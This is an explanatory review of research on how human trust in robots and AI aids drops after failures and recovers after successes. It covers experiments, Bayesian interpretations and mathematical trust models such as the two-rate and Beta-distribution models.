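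Researchers are also looking for measures of trust that don't depend on people choosing to report it. *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (Alzahrani, 2025), a Swansea University thesis, combines physiological indicators with behavioral analysis. Such measures could track trust without interrupting the task, but researchers would have to check them against ratings. In the driving experiments, for example, a measure based on time in autonomous mode would have given higher trust scores to some of the people who trusted the robot least.

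## How much more does one failure count than one success?

To compare the effects of failures and successes, researchers need a numerical trust rating after each one. Yang, Christopher Schemanske and Christine Searle collected such ratings from 75 people who did a memory task with an automated aid. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the memory test harder. On each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. The aid then recommended one of the two, they made a final choice, and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. At the end of each trial, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

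The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred. Because there were only two pictures, they could tell after every trial whether the aid had been right, even if they had ignored it.

The table shows how trust changed from one trial to the next. The standard deviations show how much participants differed from each other.

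| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Mean change in trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 | 1.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 | 4.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 | 4.6 |

Two combinations are missing because participants hardly ever abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with.

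In the table, the smallest drop in trust after a failure was about twice the largest gain after a success. But the rows also differ in how well the participants themselves did, which affected their ratings. Yang therefore compared failures with successes in cases where participants had done equally well. When both of a participant's choices were wrong, trust fell by 4.2 points after the aid failed and rose by 1.6 after it succeeded (effect size d = 0.66). When both were right, it fell by 3.7 and rose by 1.2 (d = 0.62).

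Here, d is the average difference between a participant's loss and gain in trust, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of this size would mean that about three in four participants lost more trust from a failure than they gained from a success. The other quarter would show no asymmetry or the reverse, although some of those results may only reflect noisy ratings.

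Itoh and colleagues found that operators can also lose trust in a machine that is right because they disagree with it. In Yang's study, participants chose between two pictures, so those who were wrong agreed with a wrong recommendation and those who were right disagreed with it. Failures had a larger effect than successes in both cases, so disagreement can't explain Yang's result.

Failures were rare in Lee and Moray's experiment, but they can affect trust more than successes do even when they are common. In Yang's least reliable group, the aid failed on 12 of 40 trials, and reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after a success or a failure.

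### Why trust can still rise

In round numbers, a success in Yang's experiment raised trust by 1.5 points and a failure lowered it by 4.3. The ratio is close to 3, so it takes about three successes to make up for one failure. If successes are more than about three times as common as failures, trust rises overall. Gains and losses balance at the reliability r for which

1.5 r = 4.3 (1 − r)

which gives r = 4.3 / 5.8, or about 74%. The next table applies these steps to ten trials with each of the three aids.

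| Reliability | Gain from successes | Loss from failures | Net change over ten trials | Average trust measured after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +10.5 | −12.9 | −2.4 | 56.6 |
| 80% | +12.0 | −8.6 | +3.4 | 73.8 |
| 90% | +13.5 | −4.3 | +9.2 | 81.6 |

The groups finished in the order the arithmetic predicts. Yang also concludes that people ended up trusting the less reliable aids less because they had seen more failures, each with about the usual effect.

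The balance point is a rough figure. It would be 66% if every success added 1.9 points and every failure subtracted 3.7, and 81% with the smallest gain and the largest loss in the first table.

Constant steps also predict too large a difference between the groups. Over the 39 changes between the first rating and the last, trust should have fallen by about 9 points with the 70% aid, and risen by about 13 points with the 80% aid and 36 points with the 90% aid. If the groups began at similar levels, each should have finished about 23 points above the group with the next less reliable aid. But the 80% group finished only 17 points above the 70% group, and the 90% group only 8 points above the 80% group.

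The shortfall is largest near the top of the scale, because a participant who rates the aid at 99 can't add another 1.5 points. With constant steps, trust would also keep rising or falling until it reached one end of the scale, unless the aid's reliability was exactly at the balance point. Yang cites evidence that an average person's trust instead stabilizes after repeated use of the same automation, so the steps have to change as trust does.

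This affects how to read the ratio of 3. Suppose an operator's trust moves 5% of the way toward 100 after each success and 5% of the way toward 0 after each failure. She gives both equal weight, but the number of points she gains or loses depends on where she starts:

| Trust before the trial | After a success | After a failure | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +2.50 | −2.50 | 1 |
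| 75 | +1.25 | −3.75 | 3 |
| 90 | +0.50 | −4.50 | 9 |

At a trust level of 75, her steps are close to those Yang measured. The ratings show trust asymmetry, but they don't show that people give failures more weight than they deserve. If equal weighting fully explained the asymmetry, a success or failure should have moved trust by different amounts in each group, because the groups ended at different trust levels. Yang found no significant difference, though participants varied so much in their reactions to failures that the experiment could have missed one.

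A ratio of 3 is also too small to explain why the warehouse operator is still using the joystick after a month. Her robot gets through about 19 aisles cleanly for each one in which it hits something. If she let it drive, three clean aisles would restore the trust she lost after one collision. Her distrust could last a month only if she saw very few successes, or if the collision lowered her trust much more than a wrong recommendation about a picture would.

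### One failure and 20 successes

Trust took longer to recover in an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), which Yang cites as earlier evidence of asymmetry. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Two of the groups used the aid for about two hours, during which it made 20 correct diagnoses. They rated their trust five times on a 10-point scale.

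In one group, the aid made its only wrong diagnosis at the end. Trust had been rising until then, but this failure lowered it to slightly below its starting level.

In the other group, the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the beginning as well as at the end. Trust dropped sharply after the first failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group without the early failure. The second failure lowered trust again, though by less than the first.

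Manzey and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 successes to make up for the early failure. This number is approximate, because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15, but it is far more than the three that Yang's averages imply. One possible reason is that trust was already fairly high after training, so each success had little room to raise it. Another may be that the early failure was among the first things these participants saw the aid do in the main session.

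Participants who had seen the aid fail early went on to check 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This difference lasted for the whole session, even as their trust in the aid recovered.

Their extra caution seems to have been useful. Across all four groups in the experiment, including two that worked for a shorter time, 2 of the 44 people who had already seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. An operator who keeps checking a robot closely after her trust has returned may be doing her job well.

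### Do people use a robot again after it fails?

*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) examined whether people would accept a robot's help a second time. Online participants had to find their way out of two simulated buildings and decided before each one whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long route or stopped in a corner instead of at the exit.

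In one version, participants imagined an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. Among those who used the robot in the first building, 29 of the 30 it had guided well chose it again, compared with only about half of those it had guided badly. It made little difference whether the robot had been slow or had failed to reach the exit.

In another version, participants could earn up to a dollar for getting out quickly. Bad guidance reduced reported trust by 53%, the same as in the emergency. But 42 of 60 people still chose the robot again, compared with 25 of 30 after good guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some were curious about the robot, and others thought it would do better next time or that they would do worse alone. So the same loss of trust can lead to very different losses of autonomy, depending on what people think is at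 stake.

These figures show that one failure can make people stop using a robot, but they don't measure how much a failure counts relative to a success. The results cover only people who had already chosen the robot once, so a success couldn't increase the number who used it. The experiment also had only two buildings, so it couldn't show how long people would keep refusing a robot that had improved.

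### Is the ratio 1.5?

Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a lower ratio, with failures reducing trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. Kalluri writes that a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, confirmed this ratio.

No such ratio appears in the abstract of the meta-analysis. Hancock and colleagues pooled findings about which features of the person, the robot and the situation affect trust. The results Kalluri quotes from their work are correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. This kind of correlation shows that people trust robots that perform better more, but it can't be used to calculate a ratio of loss to gain. Kalluri also gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another. Until someone identifies the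 measurements behind it, 1.5 is best treated as an assumption of his simulation.

At least one study has measured a ratio of about that size. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, average trust in one task rose by 11.2 points after the robot succeeded, then fell by 19.5 points when it failed, a ratio of 1.7. However, this ratio comes from one success followed by one failure, and participants gave their first rating before they had worked with the robot.

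In Kalluri's simulation, people and robots work on tasks together, and a failure lowers trust 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. For each run, he calculated the ratio of total trust lost to total trust gained. The last column of the table shows what this ratio would be if only successes and failures changed trust, with each failure still counting 1.5 times as much as a success.

| Robot reliability | Total loss ÷ total gain in the simulation | Expected from successes and failures alone |
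|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.17 |

People in the simulation gained more trust than they lost at every level of reliability. Kalluri had expected a figure near 1.5, and he attributes the result to the rarity of failures and to features of the simulation that repair trust. Rarity explains most of the result at 90% reliability, where the two columns nearly agree. But at 30% reliability, failures are more than twice as common as successes, so most of the trust gained probably came from other sources, such as the robots' messages to their human teammates.

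These other sources may also make the simulation a poor guide to how real operators react to failures. Of Kalluri's five scenarios, the one with the least reliable robots ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, partly because it also began with the highest trust, 70. In Yang's experiment, by contrast, people who worked with the least reliable aid ended with the lowest trust.

### Do people react to AI assistants in the same way?

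Studies of AI assistants also find that errors reduce trust, although few have collected ratings after each success and each failure. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025), 294 people rated their trust over several rounds of financial advice. Some received wrong advice in the second round, and their trust fell markedly compared with that of people who kept getting accurate advice. The difference between the two patterns accounted for about 14% of the variance in ratings. This is good evidence that a single error reduces trust, but it doesn't show how many accurate answers would make up for it.

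*Learning to Trust* (2026) comes closer to measuring the asymmetry by fitting learning rates, which describe how strongly people change their trust in response to an outcome. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for general trust was 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a correct answer. In another condition, the asymmetry reversed, with a rate of 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a correct answer. The rates were closer to equal when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy in the standard way.

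The researchers attribute this to people learning most from whichever outcome is most informative about the AI. If an AI sounds sure of everything, a confident mistake is very informative. If so, a ratio measured with one machine may not apply to another, even if both are equally reliable.

Other studies compare trust before and after a period of use, so they can't separate the effects of successes and failures:

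- In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), average trust in a planner based on a language model went from 3.97 to 3.85 on a 7-point scale, which was not a significant change. Trust in a conventional planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27.
- In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students trusted GitHub Copilot more after first using it and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, 39% reported a rise in trust and 37% a fall.

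People's own accounts vary just as widely. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said false statements by language models had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known before the survey that the models could make things up, and users who already expected errors may have had less trust to lose.

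The order of successes and failures may matter too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study, clinicians rated their trust in AI recommendations for 21 cases. Trust declined over one of the two series of cases and stayed fairly stable over the other. The researchers suggest that how trust changes depends on which cases people see, how convincing the recommendations look and where in the series the errors occur. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, found little research on the timing of errors, and its results conflict.

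In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), people worked with an AI system before, during and after a phase in which it made classification errors. Once the errors stopped, the joint performance of person and AI returned to its earlier level, as did people's self-reported reliance on the system, but their trust ratings stayed about as low as during the errors. In contrast, Manzey and colleagues found that trust recovered while people kept checking the aid more closely. Either trust or behavior can recover more slowly than the other, so a trust rating alone won't show whether an operator is ready to give a robot its autonomy back.

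## Why do failures weigh more than successes?

Someone who expects a machine to work learns much more from a failure than from a success, so their trust may fall further after a failure than it rises after a success, even if they weigh the evidence fairly. Researchers have also suggested that bad events affect people more than good ones, that failures have worse consequences, that failures are easier to notice, and that people expect machines to be perfect. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and few experiments can distinguish between them.

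### How a fair observer would react

Suppose that, from what she has heard about a new robot, an observer feels as if she had watched it succeed 19 times and fail once. She estimates its reliability as the share of successes, 19 out of 20, or 95%. If she then sees it succeed, her estimate rises to 20 out of 21, or 95.2%. If she sees it fail, her estimate drops to 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. The success adds 0.2 percentage points and the failure subtracts 4.5, although each counts as one observation.

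This is a simple form of Bayesian learning, in which a person combines their earlier belief with what they see. The imagined successes and failures represent that earlier belief, and the table shows how much depends on them.

| Imagined successes and failures | Expected reliability | Change after a success | Change after a failure | Successes needed to make up for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
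| 10 and 10 | 50% | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 |
| 15 and 5 | 75% | +1.2 | −3.6 | 3 |
| 19 and 1 | 95% | +0.2 | −4.5 | 19 |
| 190 and 10 | 95% | +0.02 | −0.5 | 19 |
| 19.8 and 0.2 | 99% | +0.05 | −4.7 | 99 |

The last column shows the imagined successes divided by the imagined failures. This ratio depends on how reliable the observer expects the robot to be, but not on how sure she is, because being surer reduces both how much a failure lowers her estimate and how much each success raises it.

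Real ratings look a lot like this, so trust asymmetry alone is no sign of bias. In Yang's memory experiment, the average gain of 1.5 points and loss of 4.3 are close to those of the observer who expects 75%. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people needed about 20 successes to make up for an early failure, and the observer who expects 95% needs 19. The gap that remained between their two groups also fits, because one failure and 19 successes bring that observer back to 95%, while 20 successes would have brought her to 97.5%.

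*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also fits this account. In the study, a robot cleared a table while a person decided whether to intervene. The more people trusted the robot, the more trust they seemed to lose after a failure and the less they seemed to gain after a success. A fair observer would respond the same way, but the pattern could also arise because ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

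Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, analyzed trust ratings from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Most people's trust fluctuated at first and then settled. A fair observer's trust would also settle, because each new outcome is a smaller share of all the outcomes she has seen.

### Where fair learning falls short

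If people learned in this way, the effect of each success or failure on trust should have differed between Yang's three groups, but it did not differ significantly. Reactions to failures varied too much to be conclusive. Gains after successes varied much less, so they are a better test. Moving trust 5.8% of the way toward 100 after a success, or toward 0 after a failure, reproduces Yang's average steps when trust is at 74. At the groups' final trust levels, this rule would add 2.5 points per success with the 70% aid and 1.1 points with the 90% aid. The experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that large, although the expected gains would have been closer together earlier on, when the groups' trust levels were more similar.

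Guo and Yang's analysis also suggests that people do more than count successes and failures. Their model is a version of the observer above that can weight failures and successes differently, and it gave failures more weight for most participants. This does not prove bias, because a trust rating is not a probability. Suppose someone correctly believes that a drone is right 80% of the time and expresses this as a trust rating of 60 out of 100. To settle at 60, the model has to give each failure about 2.7 times the weight of a success, even if that person counts them equally.

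Simple counting also fails to explain the warehouse operator's reaction. If she has watched the robot cover 2,000 aisles, she has seen about 100 collisions, and one more should lower her estimate of its reliability by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. A stronger reaction would make sense if she took the collision as a sign that the robot had changed, because its old record would then be a poor guide to how it works now. She would have been right that it had changed, but by the same reasoning she should have reconsidered once she learned that the technician had cleaned the sensor.

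### Do bad events simply count for more?

Negativity bias is a general tendency to give bad events more weight than equally large good ones. A similar idea in research on public attitudes to risk is the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1993) introduced it in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* and found that negative events at nuclear plants affected people's self-reported trust much more than positive events did.

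Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about nuclear power and food, in which people's responses depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry.

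Initial trust makes these surveys hard to interpret. People who already distrust an industry may believe bad news and doubt good news, so bad news would affect them more even if they had no general negativity bias. People who trust the industry expect things to go well, so they learn more from bad news than from good news.

Trust in an industry also depends on whether people think it is honest. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, write that people put more trust in those they see as knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. One proven lie can undo years of apparently honest statements, since a dishonest company would have made most of those statements too. A robot that clips a shelf has not deceived anyone, so Slovic's principle that trust is easier to lose than to gain may apply less strongly to robots.

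*Learning to Trust* offers a more direct test. In each of 50 trials, 200 people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. The AI was right half the time. The researchers then estimated how strongly people reacted to a given amount of surprise, which accounts for failures being more surprising when people expect success.

General trust clearly responded more strongly to errors than to correct answers only when the AI was overconfident. With the underconfident AI, it responded more strongly to correct answers. A general negativity bias should have produced a stronger response to errors whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. People also learned how much attention to give the AI's confidence. With the overconfident AI, their learning rate for this was 0.55 after a correct answer and 0.05 after an error.

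These results count against a fixed bias toward failures, but the AI's errors did not harm participants, who earned a cent for each correct judgment, including the judgment that the AI was wrong. If negativity bias appears only when a failure hurts someone, this experiment would not have shown it.

### Consequences and comparisons

Yang's experiment separated the aid's mistakes from their consequences. When people first chose the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer (d = 0.36). Yang attributes the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. People who followed the aid may also have trusted it more at that moment, so their ratings could fall further.

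Bad consequences add to the asymmetry, but it occurs without them. Even when people ignored the aid's mistakes, their trust in it fell about three times as much as it rose when the aid agreed with a right answer. Higher stakes don't always increase the loss. In the building experiment by Robinette and colleagues, bad guidance reduced trust in the robot as much when only a dollar was at stake as in an imagined emergency.

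When the aid's recommendation was correct, trust rose by 1.9 points if people used it to correct a mistake and by 1.6 if they stuck with the mistake, a difference that was not significant. Yang suggests that people who corrected their mistake gave the aid too little credit, to protect their self-esteem.

Stakes can also change what people do without changing their trust much. In the hospital delivery experiment, sending the robot out alone was worthwhile only if it succeeded on at least about 87% of deliveries. Suppose an observer starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 19 successes and one failure. After she sees the robot fail once, her estimate of its success rate is 90.5%, so she would still send it out alone. A second failure in a row lowers her estimate only to 86.4%, but she should then drive the robot herself, which takes away all its autonomy.

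People also compared the aid with themselves. Among those who ended with the right answer, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right (d = 0.53). Yang calls this a contrast effect. There was weaker evidence that a wrong recommendation lowers trust more when the person would have been right alone. Among those who ended with the wrong answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if their first choice had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong (p = 0.07).

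Skilled operators may therefore be slower to regain trust. By Yang's averages, people whose first choice was right needed between three and four successes to make up for one failure, depending on whether the failure misled them, while people whose first choice was wrong needed between two and three. The warehouse operator is good with a joystick, so seeing the robot drive down an aisle without trouble may do little to restore her trust.

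### Are failures easier to notice?

A collision interrupts an operator's work, while a robot's uneventful run down an aisle is easy to miss. If an operator notices every failure but only some of the successes, the robot will seem less reliable than it is.

For example, suppose she notices every collision but only one in five clean aisles. A robot that is 95% reliable completes 19 clean aisles for each collision, and she notices about four of them, so the robot looks about 79% reliable to her. If her trust also moved by the same steps as in Yang's experiment, it would barely rise, because gains and losses in trust balance at about 74% reliability.

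Differences in visibility can't explain the asymmetry in Yang's experiment, where participants saw every success and every failure. They probably matter more when one person supervises several robots and looks at each only when something goes wrong. Researchers could measure their effect by asking operators how many successes and failures they had seen and comparing the answers with the robots' logs.

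### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

The perfect automation schema is the idea that people expect machines to work almost perfectly but make allowances for human error. It goes back to work by Dzindolet and colleagues in the early 2000s. If it is right, people should trust a machine more than a human adviser at first, but lose more trust in the machine after the same mistake.

High expectations would slow recovery more than they would deepen the initial loss, at least for a fair observer. If she expects 99% reliability instead of 95%, with the same confidence, a failure lowers her estimate by 4.7 percentage points instead of 4.5. But she then needs 99 successes instead of 19 to return to her original estimate.

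People also seem to expect tasks that are easy for them to be easy for machines. In two target-detection experiments, participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more, than participants whose aid made only difficult errors. But an error on a task people find easy may be a poor guide to how a machine does on harder tasks, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a machine, and the reverse. The same reaction would be sensible toward a human colleague, since someone who misses an obvious target will probably miss a hidden one too.

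Recent comparisons with human advisers don't support the schema. In three experiments on loan decisions, X-ray images and a simulated chemical plant, people trusted a human expert more than an AI, and a failure did not reduce trust in the AI more than trust in the expert. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024), people assessed simulated X-rays with help from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most and the novice least. Trust fell after failures and returned once the advice was perfect again, and people were equally forgiving of all three advisers. Some earlier studies may have found more trust in the machine because the human was not an expert.

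Rieger, Manzey and colleagues name this pattern in a glossary entry in *Imperfect Automation Schema*. People trust an AI less than a human expert throughout, but their trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers.

### A human teammate's mistake

Ching Guo's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), compared a robot and a human who were in the room with the participant. Forty people built block figures by following spoken instructions, half from a humanlike robot called Navel and half from a person working for the experimenter. The instructions were correct in the first round. In the second, the teammate left out a block and admitted the mistake before participants rated their trust. The teammate then apologized, explained the error, promised to be more careful and gave correct instructions in the third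 round.

| Average rating | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the apology and round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend on the teammate | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
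| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

In the fitted model, overall trust in the human fell by 1.29 points and trust in the robot by 0.34, although Guo had expected the robot to lose more. Trust in the human then ended slightly below where it began, while trust in the robot ended higher than it began.

The separate ratings suggest a less surprising explanation. Belief in the teammate's competence fell almost equally, by 1.98 points for the human and 1.80 for the robot. The robot's overall loss was small mainly because people rated it much more benevolent after the second round than after the first, perhaps because it had taken the blame. Willingness to depend on the teammate fell to almost the same level for both, but it had started higher for the human.

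The evidence that trust in the human recovered less completely is also weak. The estimated shortfall was 0.18 points, with a 95% credible interval from a loss of 0.55 to a gain of 0.19, so trust in the human may have recovered fully. People still ended up less willing to depend on the robot than on the human, by an estimated 0.75 points.

With 20 people per group, the study can't rule out moderate differences between reactions to humans and robots. It also can't show whether one failure outweighed one success, because the only success after the mistake came with an apology. But the study and the work of Rieger and colleagues together make it unlikely that the sharp loss of trust after a mistake is specific to machines.

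### How to separate learning from bias

Yang's aids were right on at least 70% of trials. At that reliability, fair learning and negativity bias both predict that failures will change trust more than successes. A better test would include machines that people expect to fail. Experimenters could show participants a machine's record on 20 earlier trials and then let them watch one more. The table gives the resulting change in estimated reliability, in percentage points, for someone who treats that record as their starting belief.

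| Successes in the record | Gain after a success | Loss after a failure, counted once | Loss after a failure, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 of 20 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 of 20 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

If a robot has succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, an unbiased observer's estimate of its reliability should rise as much after a success as it falls after a failure, so a larger fall would point to bias. If it has succeeded in 5 of 20, a success should move the estimate three times as much as a failure.

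Experimenters would also have to ask people, before and after the new trial, how likely the machine is to succeed. Someone who starts at 75% and counts failures twice lowers their estimate almost six times as much after a failure as they raise it after a success. Someone who counts failures and successes equally but expects 85% reliability has nearly the same ratio, so experimenters can't tell the two apart without knowing what each expected. It also helps to ask for a probability as well as a trust rating, because Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a probability but not in a rating.

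Experimenters could test the effect of consequences by paying participants for the machine's successes on half of the trials and for its failures on the other half. The bias would be against bad outcomes if failures weighed more only when they cost participants money, and against failure itself if they weighed more even when participants profited from them. Repeating the experiment with a human adviser who has the same record would show whether people judge machines more harshly.

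## How do mathematical models represent fast loss and slow recovery?

A mathematical model of trust is a rule for how trust changes each time the robot succeeds or fails. Researchers use such models to predict an operator's trust without constantly asking for ratings, and to calculate how a difference in size between single gains and losses of trust adds up over many tasks.

### A model with two step sizes

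The two-rate model has one step size for successes and a larger one for failures. If T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

- after a success, T becomes T + a(1 − T);
- after a failure, T becomes T − bT.

A success moves trust a fraction *a* of the way to 1, and a failure moves it a fraction *b* of the way to 0, so trust always stays between 0 and 1.

The examples here use illustrative values, a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, that don't come from an experiment. With these values, one failure lowers trust from 0.76 to 0.53. The next success adds only 0.02, and it takes about 13 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.76.

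For a robot with reliability p, the average change in trust per task is the average gain from successes minus the average loss from failures:

pa(1 − T) − (1 − p)bT

Gains and losses cancel at the level

T* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Trust tends to rise when it is below T* and fall when it is above, so average trust settles at T*. If a and b were equal, T* would equal the robot's reliability, p. When b is larger than a, T* is below p.

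The average change can also be written as k(T* − T), where

k = pa + (1 − p)b

On average, then, each task closes a share k of the gap between trust and T*.

| Reliability | Level where trust settles (T*) | Share of the gap closed per task (k) | Tasks to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.100 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.075 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.0625 | 10.7 |

Suppose a robot's reliability drops from 95% to 80%, stays there for a long time and then returns to 95%. Average trust falls from 0.76 toward 0.40, completing 90% of the drop in about 22 tasks. Once reliability returns to 95%, trust takes about 36 tasks to regain 90% of what it lost.

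Trust falls faster than it rises because k is an average of the two step sizes, a and b, weighted by how often each occurs. An unreliable robot fails more often, so more of the steps are large. If a and b were equal, k would be the same at every reliability, and trust would rise as fast as it fell.

In this model, average trust always returns to 0.76 eventually, so the model represents trust asymmetry and slow recovery but not incomplete recovery. It counts only tasks whose outcome the operator sees.

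The illustrative b is probably too large for mild failures. If trust had settled by the end of Yang's memory experiment, the formula for T* implies that b was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times as large as a with the 70, 80 and 90% aids. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, trust would move halfway to its new level in about 11 tasks after reliability fell and about 13 after it rose, so recovery would be only slightly slower than loss.

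### A model in which experience builds up

With fixed step sizes, the thousandth failure has as much effect as the first, provided trust is at the same level. Guo and Yang instead let the steps shrink. In their model, trust follows a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which serve as running totals of good and bad experience. The predicted trust rating is the mean of the curve:

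α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β represent a person's attitude before they have seen the robot work.

Guo and Yang designed the model to have three properties that earlier experiments had suggested:

- **Continuity:** present trust depends on previous trust, because the totals carry over from one task to the next.
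- **Negativity bias:** failures usually change trust more than successes do, provided wᶠ is larger than wˢ. When trust is very low, a success can still have the larger effect.
- **Stabilization:** trust settles down with experience, because each new outcome is a smaller part of the totals.

The model is closely related to the two-rate model. A success moves trust a fraction wˢ / (α + β + wˢ) of the way to 1, and a failure moves it wᶠ / (α + β + wᶠ) of the way to 0. Both fractions shrink as α + β grows. If the robot's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles at the value given by the formula for T*, with wˢ and wᶠ in place of a and b.

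The next table applies this to early failures, using made-up weights of 2 for a success and 5 for a failure, starting totals of 6 and 4, and a robot that is 90% reliable.

| When the failure happens | Trust before | Trust after | Successes in a row needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first task | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 |
| After 20 tasks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 8 |
| After 100 tasks | 0.78 | 0.76 | 9 |

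An early failure causes a much larger drop, but successes also have a larger effect early on, so trust recovers in fewer tasks.

In this model, trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so their order doesn't matter. After 19 successes and one failure, trust is 0.83 whether the failure came first or last. In the two-rate model, starting from the same 0.60, trust would end at 0.78 if the failure came first and 0.59 if it came last. Experimenters could tell the models apart by giving two groups the same outcomes in a different order. Yanco, Desai and their colleagues claim that early drops in reliability impede recovery. One way to read this claim is that an early failure makes people discount later successes, and neither model has a mechanism for that.

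Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability never changes. This seriously limits the model's use for studying recovery after a repair. With the weights above, an operator who had watched 2,000 aisles at 95% reliability would have trust of 0.88. If the robot then dropped to 80% for 100 aisles, her trust would fall only to 0.87. Real operators who see that many collisions in a short time presumably react more strongly.

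Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, applied a more flexible version of the model to a robot arm that carries tiles. They score the arm's movements at each of 20 steps in a task, so the trust estimate can change before the task ends. For each person, they fit the weights for success and failure and a constant for how much trust depends on its history. Letting old experience fade keeps the totals from growing without limit, so the trust estimate can still adjust when the robot changes.

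*TIP* (2023) extends the Beta-distributed model of trust to teams of several people and robots. A person's trust in a robot can change when a teammate reports how much they trust it. In such a model, the warehouse operator could regain some trust from a colleague's good experience without letting the robot drive.

### How accurate are its predictions?

Guo and Yang tested their model on the trust ratings from the drone task, in which 39 people looked for threats with the help of alerts that were right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. They predicted each person's trust from that person's first ten ratings, one further rating every ten trials, and the data on the other 38 people.

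Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek. The error of Guo and Yang's model fell to 0.059 when people gave a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials.

These results support using the model to predict ratings, but they provide little evidence about negativity bias. Guo and Yang attribute the model's advantage to its shrinking steps and to its predictions, which cannot fall outside the rating scale. A version that weighted success and failure equally would share both features, but their comparison did not include one.

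The comparison also put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. Guo and Yang removed one of its main sources of evidence, data on when people intervened, so that all three models would use the same record of the drones' performance.

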